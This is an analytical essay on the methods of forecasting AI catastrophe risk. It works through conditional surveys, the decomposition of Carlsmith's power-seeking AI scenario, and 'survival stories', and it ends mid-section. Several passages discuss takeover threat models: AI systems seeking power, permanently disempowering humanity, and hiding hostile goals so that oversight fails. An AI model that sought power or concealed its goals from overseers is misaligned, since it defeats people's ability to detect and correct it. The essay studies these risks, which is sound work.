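Suppose two readers hold the same beliefs about the scenario "By 2035, an AI system seizes control of a country's power grid and keeps it for a month." Both see a 50% chance that some system tries this, a 20% chance that the attempt gets past the grid's security, and a 20% chance that the engineers then fail to regain control within the month.

One reader multiplies the three probabilities and answers 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%. The other takes it as given that the security and the engineers fail, so the only open question is whether a system tries, and answers 50%. The two readers already agree about AI, so arguing about it would not reduce the factor of 25 between their answers.

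A story about a catastrophe has to describe obstacles being overcome, and a reader can either estimate how likely that is or accept it as given. Accepting it is an easy mistake to make when the question asks for the probability of the whole scenario. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) had eight researchers rate five written scenarios and found that their rankings were highly mixed. Some of the differences apparently arose because researchers who gave low estimates took the obstacles into account, while those who gave high estimates assumed they had been overcome.

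A sentence of instructions would help, such as "Assume that the AI system exists, but allow for the chance that the safeguards stop it." The writer then has to specify the safeguards.

### With and without safeguards

In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe when they assumed that nobody takes further action. When they assumed mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

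The fall from 18 to five is a count of risks above 10%, so it doesn't show how far the estimates moved. With mitigations in place, the experts still put all 24 risks above 5%, so the risks that dropped below 10% ended up between 5% and 10%. Some of them may have fallen by only a percentage point.

Neither count measures how likely the mitigations are. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the University of Queensland that labs and governments have limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety because AI development is so competitive. An expert who agrees with him should have an overall estimate close to their estimate for no action. Another expert who gives the same two conditional estimates but expects strict laws within a year could have a much lower overall estimate.

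### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The ninth LEAP survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, used AI progress as the condition. Respondents gave the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, once for a world where AI progress by 2030 is slow and once for a world where it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for the experts:

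| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 | 5 |

The institute says that risk increases "roughly 5x" from slow to rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The exact figure for 2030 deserves little weight, because the ratio would also have been 5 if the slow-progress median had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, and few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between those two probabilities.

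There is good reason to expect the ratio to fall with time, though, because the condition covers progress only up to 2030. AI could still speed up in the 70 years after that, so the 2% for 2100 includes futures where machines overtake people in 2045. By 2100, the two worlds may differ in little more than how early AI advanced. A writer who wants to know how dangerous the century would be if AI never became very capable has to make that the condition.

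The experts also gave the probability of a catastrophe this large from any cause. Their median for 2100 was 15% under rapid progress. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Dividing the 2% AI risk under slow progress by 30% gives a total risk of about 7%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes in both scenarios. This is crude arithmetic on medians, but it suggests that the experts took the condition to be about AI and not as a sign of a more dangerous century.

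The published medians can't show whether stating the condition brought the experts closer together. Suppose five experts give 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% under slow progress, so the median is 2% and the highest answer is 16 times the lowest. Under rapid progress, the median would be 10% if they gave 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, with the highest answer 1.5 times the lowest. It would also be 10% if they gave 0.5%, 2%, 10%, 40% and 80%, with the highest answer 160 times the lowest.

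In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They still disagreed about the protective laws that some of them expected smaller disasters to prompt. LEAP's condition specifies what AI can do but not how governments respond, so two experts can accept the same rapid progress and still assume very different government responses.

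On a separate question about when a major government will restrict an AI release, some respondents argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action. Others took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached the dangerous threshold and that early restrictions were therefore more likely. The same event can thus lead two people to opposite assumptions about what a government will do when a scenario doesn't specify it.

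### The same scenarios applied to the economy

Quartiles are available for economic forecasts made under the same three scenarios. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast growth, employment, inequality and other features of the US economy, both unconditionally and assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They also estimated how likely each scenario was. The survey took eight hours on average.

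These are the economists' central forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for 2025 to 2029:

| Assumed AI progress | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Slow | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Rapid | 2.9% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

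Telling the economists how far AI gets by 2030 did very little to make them agree about growth. Their forecasts moved closer together in percentage points under slow and moderate progress and further apart under rapid progress, but the ratio between the quartiles hardly changed.

The median forecasts of economists and AI experts were further apart when both groups assumed rapid AI progress. Without that assumption, the median economist expected economic growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 3.0%. With it, they expected 3.5% and 5.3%. The gap grew from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, and the ratio from 1.2 to 1.5.

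Specifying the scenario could remove little disagreement between economists and AI experts, because they already mostly agreed about how likely it was. On average, economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61%, and AI experts gave it 62%. They disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, but little of this showed in their overall forecasts because both groups thought rapid progress was the least likely of the three scenarios. The concerned and skeptical forecasters of 2023 were in a similar position.

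### The pace of progress or its effects

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by applying the law of total variance twice, to separate the variance in forecasts by scenario as well as by forecaster.

As in the LEAP analysis, they fitted a distribution to each respondent's range of answers and pooled the distributions. One can picture the pooled result as a lottery, which draws a scenario according to the economists' average probabilities, then an economist, with those who think that scenario likely having more chances, and finally a growth rate from that economist's distribution. The variance of the growth rates splits into four parts, which for 2030 are:

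| Source of variation in the economists' forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

On these figures, Cunningham was wrong about economists. Disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for over 50 times as much of the variance as disagreement about its pace. The gap is even larger for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about pace accounts for 0.2%.

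A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. But that figure is the sum of the table's last two rows, and nearly all of it comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will occur.

Economists disagree about the pace of progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. This disagreement contributes only 0.3% because economists expect fairly similar growth whichever scenario occurs. Even if every economist had been certain of one scenario, disagreement about the pace could not have contributed more than the 5.2% for both rows.

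Karger and colleagues collected full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the overall forecast, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios into one. An economist who is sure of slow progress and another who is sure of moderate progress therefore count as disagreeing about AI's effects. But the effect of merging is too small to make Cunningham's claim correct. The medians for the two scenarios are 2.0% and 2.6%, so if half the economists were certain of one and half of the other, their forecasts would lie 0.3 points either side of the middle, a variance of 0.09. Even this extreme split would explain only 4% of the total variance of about 2.23, or a quarter of the 16.1%.

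Respondents may also have pictured different things when reading the same scenario. The scenarios combined mental work with robotics, and "rapid" has no upper limit, so one economist may have imagined AI just past the boundary and another far more advanced AI. Some disagreement about the pace of progress would then look like disagreement about its effects. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. That is fairly reassuring, but it is based on written explanations, where respondents could only mention assumptions they noticed they were making.

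A larger problem for anyone writing scenarios is that "effects" has to cover how quickly AI is adopted. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay its use. An economist who expects firms to adopt capable AI within three years and one who expects it to take 20 therefore disagree about effects. The economists' reasons included the slow adoption of earlier technologies such as electricity, trade wars, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips. A longer description could have stated many of these, so part of the 16.1% is still disagreement about circumstances.

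These findings concern growth and jobs, and the results could be different for catastrophe. If progress is rapid, the median growth forecast rises from 2.0% to 3.3%, whereas LEAP's median probability of catastrophe rises at least fivefold. Disagreement about the pace of progress could therefore explain more of the disagreement about catastrophe than about growth.

Still, it has less room than one might expect. Suppose two people accept LEAP's medians for 2100, which are 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and treat moderate progress like slow. One gives rapid progress a probability of 6.7% and the other 20%, which were the economists' lower and upper quartiles. Their overall estimates are

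0.067 × 10% + 0.933 × 2% ≈ 2.5%, and

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

These estimates differ by a factor of 1.4. Even if one person were certain of rapid progress and the other certain it wouldn't happen, their estimates would be 10% and 2%, a factor of five apart. The concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 were more than a hundredfold apart. Disagreement about progress up to 2030 could explain only a small part of a gap that large, unless people's conditional forecasts also differed greatly.

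### A condition is also a clue

A conditional forecast estimates what else we should expect if we learn that something has happened, which can differ from what would happen if we made it happen. Subtracting LEAP's 2% from its 10% therefore doesn't show that rapid progress causes 8 points of extra risk.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses an election to explain the difference. Suppose forecasters say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it might then stay bad. The forecast would be correct, but readers could not tell from it whether voting for Democrats harms the economy.

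The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose governments are careless in half of all possible futures and careful in the other half. AI improves rapidly in 40% of the careless futures and 10% of the careful ones. The chance of catastrophe is 10% under careless governments and 2% under careful ones, however fast AI improves.

In this example, 80% of the futures with rapid progress have careless governments, so the chance of catastrophe given rapid progress is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. Only 40% of the futures without rapid progress have careless governments, so the chance there is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. Rapid progress appears to add more than 3 points of risk, although the example assumes it adds none. In reality it probably does add some, but the difference between two conditional forecasts can't show how much.

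Karger and colleagues face this problem when they estimate job losses. The median economist expects 59.2% of adults to be in the labor force in 2050 under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. They use this 4.2-point difference to estimate that AI would account for around 10 million lost jobs. They acknowledge that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, so the estimate doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of AI progress.

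One remedy is to hold more circumstances fixed. If the forecaster gives separate estimates for careful and careless governments, the apparent effect in the example disappears. But each extra yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of combinations, so ten of them make 2^10 = 1,024, far too many to ask a person about. Alexander suggests that AI forecasting systems could give estimates for them all, though he notes that nobody has studied how well this works.

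The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to measure it with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change only one thing and play on many times. This gives them the true causal effect of each change to compare with the forecasts, though the results may not carry over well to the real world.

A condition can also cause problems if the outcome could occur before the condition is settled. LEAP's condition describes AI by 2030, but a catastrophe could come in 2028. If a tenth of humanity died that year, companies would probably struggle to reach the rapid scenario two years later, so assuming that they reach it implicitly rules out some of the catastrophes the question is about. It's safer to use a condition that is settled before the period in which the outcome can occur.

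### Seeing both versions

Respondents who forecast under both a slow scenario and a rapid one can see that the question writer expects their answers to differ. They may exaggerate the difference to show that they noticed how the scenarios differ, or because each description makes the other seem more extreme.

LEAP's cybercrime forecasts give some reason for suspicion. The median expert expects the FBI to record losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. But AI in 2030 can't cause crimes in 2026, and about five months of 2026 had already passed when the experts answered. If about $10 billion had already been lost by then, the remaining losses would be $15 billion in the slow scenario and $21 billion in the rapid one, which is 40% higher.

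Some difference makes sense, because rapid progress by 2030 would probably begin to show in 2026. A 40% difference within seven months seems too large to me for that alone to explain, though we can't tell from the forecasts how the experts arrived at it.

A survey writer can test whether showing both versions exaggerates the gap between answers by randomly assigning respondents to see only the slow version, only the rapid one, or both. If the gap is larger among those who saw both, the comparison is probably adding to it. But people who see only one version can't check whether their answers to the two would be consistent.

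### Conditions that nobody expects

A conditional forecast is harder to make when the condition seems absurd. Bouchard called even LEAP's slow scenario "extremely aggressive". A respondent who shares that view has to imagine a world she has never seriously considered to make a forecast for the rapid scenario, and she may instead adjust her ordinary forecast a little.

Something like this may have happened to the economists. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently. If so, the forecast of 3.5% growth in a world with superhuman machines partly reflects the 20th-century data they were shown.

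The pooled forecast for a scenario comes disproportionately from people who find it more likely, because the pooling method gives less weight to those who find it improbable. In the forecast for rapid progress, an economist who gave that scenario a 20% chance counts about three times as much as one who gave it 6.7%, apart from adjustments for who took part. This weighting is sensible if the people who expect a scenario have thought harder about it.

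An extreme condition can make an otherwise clear outcome unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), describes the reasoning of respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth. Some wondered whether economic expansion into outer space would count toward US GDP, and others thought that the United States might no longer exist. US GDP, which would ordinarily pass the clarity test, may not pass it in such a future.

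People also struggle to make their conditional and overall forecasts consistent. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects growth of 4% with it and 2% without it. Her uncertainty about the scenario alone means her overall forecast should have a standard deviation of at least 1 percentage point. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, her answers are inconsistent. Karger and colleagues found inconsistencies of this general kind in 11% to 21% of the economists' forecasts, depending on the question, and removed those forecasts from the variance analysis. Some of the inconsistencies may have come from the fitted curves rather than the economists.

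For the probability of a catastrophe, a writer can run a simpler check. The overall probability of harm must be at least P(C) × P(harm given C), so

P(C) ≤ P(harm) / P(harm given C).

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. To be consistent, any one person who does this must give the condition a probability of less than 25%. If she also says that such AI will probably arrive by 2070, she has to change at least one of her three answers.

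## Splitting a scenario into steps

A forecaster who estimates how likely a condition is, and then how likely harm is given that condition, has split a scenario into two steps. A writer can go further and describe a catastrophe as a chain of events. She asks how probable each event is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the answers. Forecasters call this *decomposition*. For three events, the rule is

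P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The rule is exact however closely the events are related, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier events having happened. Survey writers like it because people misjudge detailed stories when they judge them whole, and because two people who disagree about the product can see which step they disagree about.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

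The best-known decomposition in this field is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The paper considers catastrophes before 2070 that involve what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

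| Step | Claim, given all the earlier steps | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
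| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion in damage. | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives

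0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith calls this number highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. An increase of that size doesn't require a large change in any single step, since raising each of the first five probabilities by a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74% and 40% becomes 46%, takes the product to 10%.

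### How small differences compound

Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 50% probability and another gives each step 75%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 at every step, but multiplying the steps gives 1.6% and 18% for the whole scenario, which differ by a factor of 11. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 25 at each step to 16 for the whole scenario. Whether they disagree more about the scenario than about its steps therefore depends on the measure.

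Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities on Carlsmith's premises. The 12 who let it publish their answers gave overall probabilities ranging from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares, a difference of nearly four million times. Thorstad gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment, while Carlsmith gave 40% to each. These two steps account for most of the difference between their overall estimates.

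The compounding is easier to see in the answers of reviewers with less extreme estimates. The table shows answers from Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The last column gives the median answers of a group of superforecasters.

| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 65% | 80% |
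| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 80% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

Lifland's overall probability is 74 times Garfinkel's, but they differ at any single step by at most a factor of 5, on alignment difficulty. The differences at the other steps range from a factor of 1.1 on incentives to 2.7 on disempowerment. Lifland gave the higher probability at every step, so none of the differences offset each other when the steps are multiplied.

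Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, came much closer to Carlsmith's estimate. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he would now put at about 4%. He was somewhat more optimistic about possible remedies but considered the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed

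The forecasting company Good Judgment collected the superforecasters' answers. Twenty-one of them worked through the premises on their own in September 2022. They later discussed the questions as a team, and others joined. The company took the medians in the table from everyone's last answers in May 2023.

These superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the chain. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, and his probabilities multiply to 21%. For the second half, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They thought it quite likely that people would build powerful systems that are hard to keep from seeking power, but they expected people to stop those systems before a takeover. In a survey that asked only for the overall probability, the superforecasters would have appeared less worried than Carlsmith, and their greater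 concern about the technical problem would not have shown.

The last step is whether humanity's permanent loss of power to AI would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. Someone who thinks the AI systems might do wonderful things with the future can give this step a low probability without forecasting different events. If the writer drops the step and makes the loss of power itself the outcome, the gap between Carlsmith's product and the product of the superforecasters' medians falls from a factor of 25 to a factor of 10. So part of the gap came from what counts as a catastrophe, a question that a better specification can remove from the forecast.

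The superforecasters also disagreed with one another. These are the quartiles of the answers they gave alone, leaving out the few that weren't usable numbers:

| Step | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% | 90% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 70% | 95% | 1.4 |
| Alignment difficulty | 39% | 70% | 1.8 |
| High-impact failures | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Disempowerment | 1% | 29% | 29 |
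| Catastrophe | 20% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Overall | 0.1% | 4% | 40 |

The ratio of 40 is rough, because the upper quartile falls in a wide gap between answers of 0.8% and 5%. Still, the answers to each step are closer together than the overall answers, though only slightly so for disempowerment. The superforecasters broadly agreed on the first three steps and disagreed mostly about what happens once the systems are in use.

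A person at the lower quartile on all six steps would get an overall answer of about 0.001%, and a person at the upper quartile on all six would get 8.5%. The middle half of the superforecasters' actual overall answers spans a much narrower range, because those who gave a low answer on one step often gave a high answer on another. Garfinkel and Lifland, by contrast, differ in the same direction on every step, as people do when a general outlook drives all their answers.

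Some of this disagreement is still about wording. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts, one for each of two meanings of "strategic awareness". The reviewers' questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, describes some of the claims as "imprecisely operationalized" and asks only for a loose sense of what the reviewer thinks. Carlsmith would have liked more precise premises, but he warns that overly precise ones would cover fewer of the scenarios that worry him.

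### Do long chains push estimates down?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. He objects partly to the method. He and others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that multiplying the probabilities of many steps is a "multiple-stage fallacy" that makes almost anything look improbable.

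Splitting a scenario into steps can make it seem too unlikely if the forecaster ignores the earlier steps when estimating the later ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires four failures in a row, and that governments and companies are equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent. Each failure has a 20% chance if they are competent and an 80% chance if they are incompetent. Before anything has happened, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 0.5^4, about 6%. But every failure is evidence of incompetence, which makes the next one more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, and their product is about 21%. To estimate the fourth step correctly, the forecaster has to assume that the first three failures have happened and consider what they imply about competence.

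Avoiding extreme answers also lowers the overall estimate. A forecaster who never goes above 95%, even for steps that are practically certain, cuts her estimate by about half over 14 such steps. This also affects the spread of estimates, because it caps the high ones while still allowing very low ones. If nobody gives more than 90% to any of six steps, no overall estimate can exceed 53%, but a skeptic who gives 10% to each ends up at 0.0001%.

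Finally, a catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even if they had no strong incentive to. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

Several respondents gave overall estimates well above the product of their own steps. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, but that person's overall estimate was 15%. The superforecasters' median overall estimate of 1% was five times the product of their median steps, though multiplying medians is only a rough check. These differences would be expected if the objection is right, but they could also come from routes outside the chain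 or from inconsistency, and they don't show which estimate is better.

Carlsmith replies that judging the conclusion directly, or in very few steps, has the opposite problem, because it can make people overlook how many things have to happen. Some events do have many requirements, and a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he says he doesn't see giving up decomposition as a solution.

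He also tried a shorter chain of three steps. He gave 65% to the systems being feasible, 35% to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones, and 20% to the deployed systems causing an existential catastrophe, which again comes to about 5%. This is a weak test, as he more or less concedes, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. A stronger test would randomly assign new respondents to the short or the long chain and compare their results.

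Carlsmith's short version is more useful for comparing him with Soares, whose review used nearly the same three steps and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. Soares's product is still 17 times Carlsmith's, so the number of steps explains little of the gap, unless habits from the long version distorted Carlsmith's short one. Soares expects alignment to be very hard and society to respond incompetently, and Carlsmith is less sure of both.

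### Counting the ways to survive

A writer can also build the chain from ways in which things go well. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
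- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They compare the four stories to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a disaster gets through only if every slice has a hole in its path. The probability of doom is therefore the probability that the first story fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on.

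This still multiplies the probabilities of failures, as Carlsmith's argument does, but the respondent now has to defend different claims. A skeptic can reject a story about destruction as speculative, but when given the survival stories she has to say which one she believes, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that each has serious problems. Money and talent are flowing into AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though every country would gain by cheating. Powerful systems are likely to have goals that conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and because we plan to control them. Oversight of arbitrarily powerful systems would have to be arbitrarily reliable.

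"AI Survival Stories" concludes that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in the four survival stories, the ways humanity might avoid being destroyed by AI. But a low estimate of the risk doesn't require extreme confidence in any of them. If each has a 68% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.32^4, or about 1%. The weak point is the assumption that the chance stays at 68% after earlier failures. AI systems with hostile goals might also be good at hiding them, so a failure of alignment could make oversight less likely to work. If oversight works only 30% of the time in that case, the probability of doom rises to about 2%.

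That probability isn't comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years rather than to 2070. They also count extinction, a drastic fall in population and a loss of human autonomy as doom, but not futures in which AI systems rule and people still make most of their own choices.

Any one of the survival stories is enough for survival. Soares thinks the argument for survival should instead list many things that all have to go right. This choice of structure can affect the risk estimate more than anything the respondent believes. Suppose she answers 65% to every question she is unsure about. She gets a risk of about 8% if six things must all go wrong for a catastrophe, but if six things must all go right for survival, she gets about an 8% chance of survival and so a 92% risk. A writer who suspects that respondents are answering this way can ask half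 of them about the steps to catastrophe and the other half about the steps to survival.

### Steps that someone can measure

Other risk models use less dramatic scenarios, whose steps are easier to observe. In late 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into stages taken from a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. It then estimates four quantities: how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage each successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage.

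SaferAI's experts saw how well AI systems score on tests of hacking skill and judged how a system with a given score would change each quantity, rather than estimating the damage directly. They used the Delphi method, and SaferAI also had language models play the part of experts. It then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its range and multiplies the values. This produces a range for the damage instead of a single number.

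The width of that range depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose each of the four quantities could be too high or too low by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3^2 = 9 in either direction. If they are all in the same direction, because an expert overrates AI in general, the factor is 3^4 = 81. Carlsmith tried a similar simulation with his six premises. It narrowed his range of 1% to 40% a little, but he notes that it left out some of the correlations.

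Cyberattacks happen often, so a company can compare at least some of these estimates with what attackers do, but nobody can make that comparison for disempowerment.

### Whether any chain can justify the number

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no method grounds these probability estimates well enough for governments to act on them. They published the essay in 2024 and republished it in 2026, adding in a preface that the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

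They see three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic. She could work from past cases, as a car insurer does, but no past cases resemble human extinction by AI. She could deduce the probability from a reliable model of the world. Sherlock Holmes does this when he puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds, because he knows the man is working through a fixed set of plaster busts, one of which contains a jewel. Astronomers do something similar for asteroid impacts, which are purely physical, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The remaining way is subjective judgment, and they warn that people give a guess more credit once it has a number attached.

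Multiplying the probabilities is the only deductive part of a decomposition, though the whole exercise looks like deduction. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is his judgment, not a result derived from a theory of how societies respond to dangerous machines, and multiplying it by five other judgments yields a number that still rests on judgment. He says much the same and offers the numbers mainly because they communicate his views more clearly than phrases like "significant risk".

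Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on such forecasts. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, so it owes them an explanation. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey, which he considers extremely valuable. Their argument therefore doesn't count against using a chain to find out where two people disagree, which only requires them to report what they think.

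Cotra's *Science and speculation* (May 2026) replied to the original essay. She worries about existential risk from AI far more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but she sympathizes with their standard for policy. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumors even when they are good evidence. This strictness makes science slow: Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, about 80 years before there was anything like a consensus. But she expects that if governments relied less on established science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to make thoughtful rules for AI.

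Cotra also thinks that these cautious norms have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI is changing faster than anyone can study it. Her example is a METR experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, some participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. She still hopes for a consensus in time, partly because events have settled some old arguments, such as whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without supervision.

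Those arguments bear on Carlsmith's incentives step, and splitting the scenario into a chain of steps makes it easy to calculate how agreement on a step would change the estimates. Suppose everyone became certain of the timelines and incentives steps but kept their other answers the same. Carlsmith's 5% would become about 10%, Garfinkel's 0.4% would become 1.7%, and Lifland's 30% would become 51%. The ratio between Lifland's and Garfinkel's estimates would fall from 74 to 30. But the ratio between Carlsmith's product and the product of the superforecasters' medians would rise from 25 to 34, because the superforecasters had already given both steps higher probabilities than he had.

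## Choosing the form of the answer

After settling the event, the date, the circumstances and the steps, a survey writer still has to decide how respondents will answer. Respondents can type a percentage, state odds, or predict what other people will say. This choice can change an estimate far more than any of the rewordings described so far.

### Five percent or one in 15 million

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 912 college graduates, which it had run alongside its tournament on existential risk. When the institute asked for percentages, the median respondent gave human extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and extinction caused by AI a 2% chance.

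The institute then ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. It showed them ten probabilities for reference, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | Ratio |
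|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

By comparison, the final estimates of the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023 differed by a factor of about 170.

The two opinions in the table seem incompatible. At 5%, extinction is 15,000 times as probable as dying from lightning, and at 1 in 15 million it is one-fiftieth as probable.

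Neither median is a reliable measure of what the public thinks. If the risk is the same every year, 1 in 15 million by 2100 comes to about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. At that rate humanity could expect to last longer than animals have existed, and few people would defend such confidence if they saw what it implied. But 5% is a convenient answer for someone who thinks extinction is possible but unlikely and has never considered how unlikely.

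The form of the answer affected the relative size of the risks less than it affected the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they gave odds. These are crude ratios of medians, but they suggest that surveys can provide some information about how people rank AI among the dangers, even if the level of any answer can't be trusted.

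### The odds or the examples?

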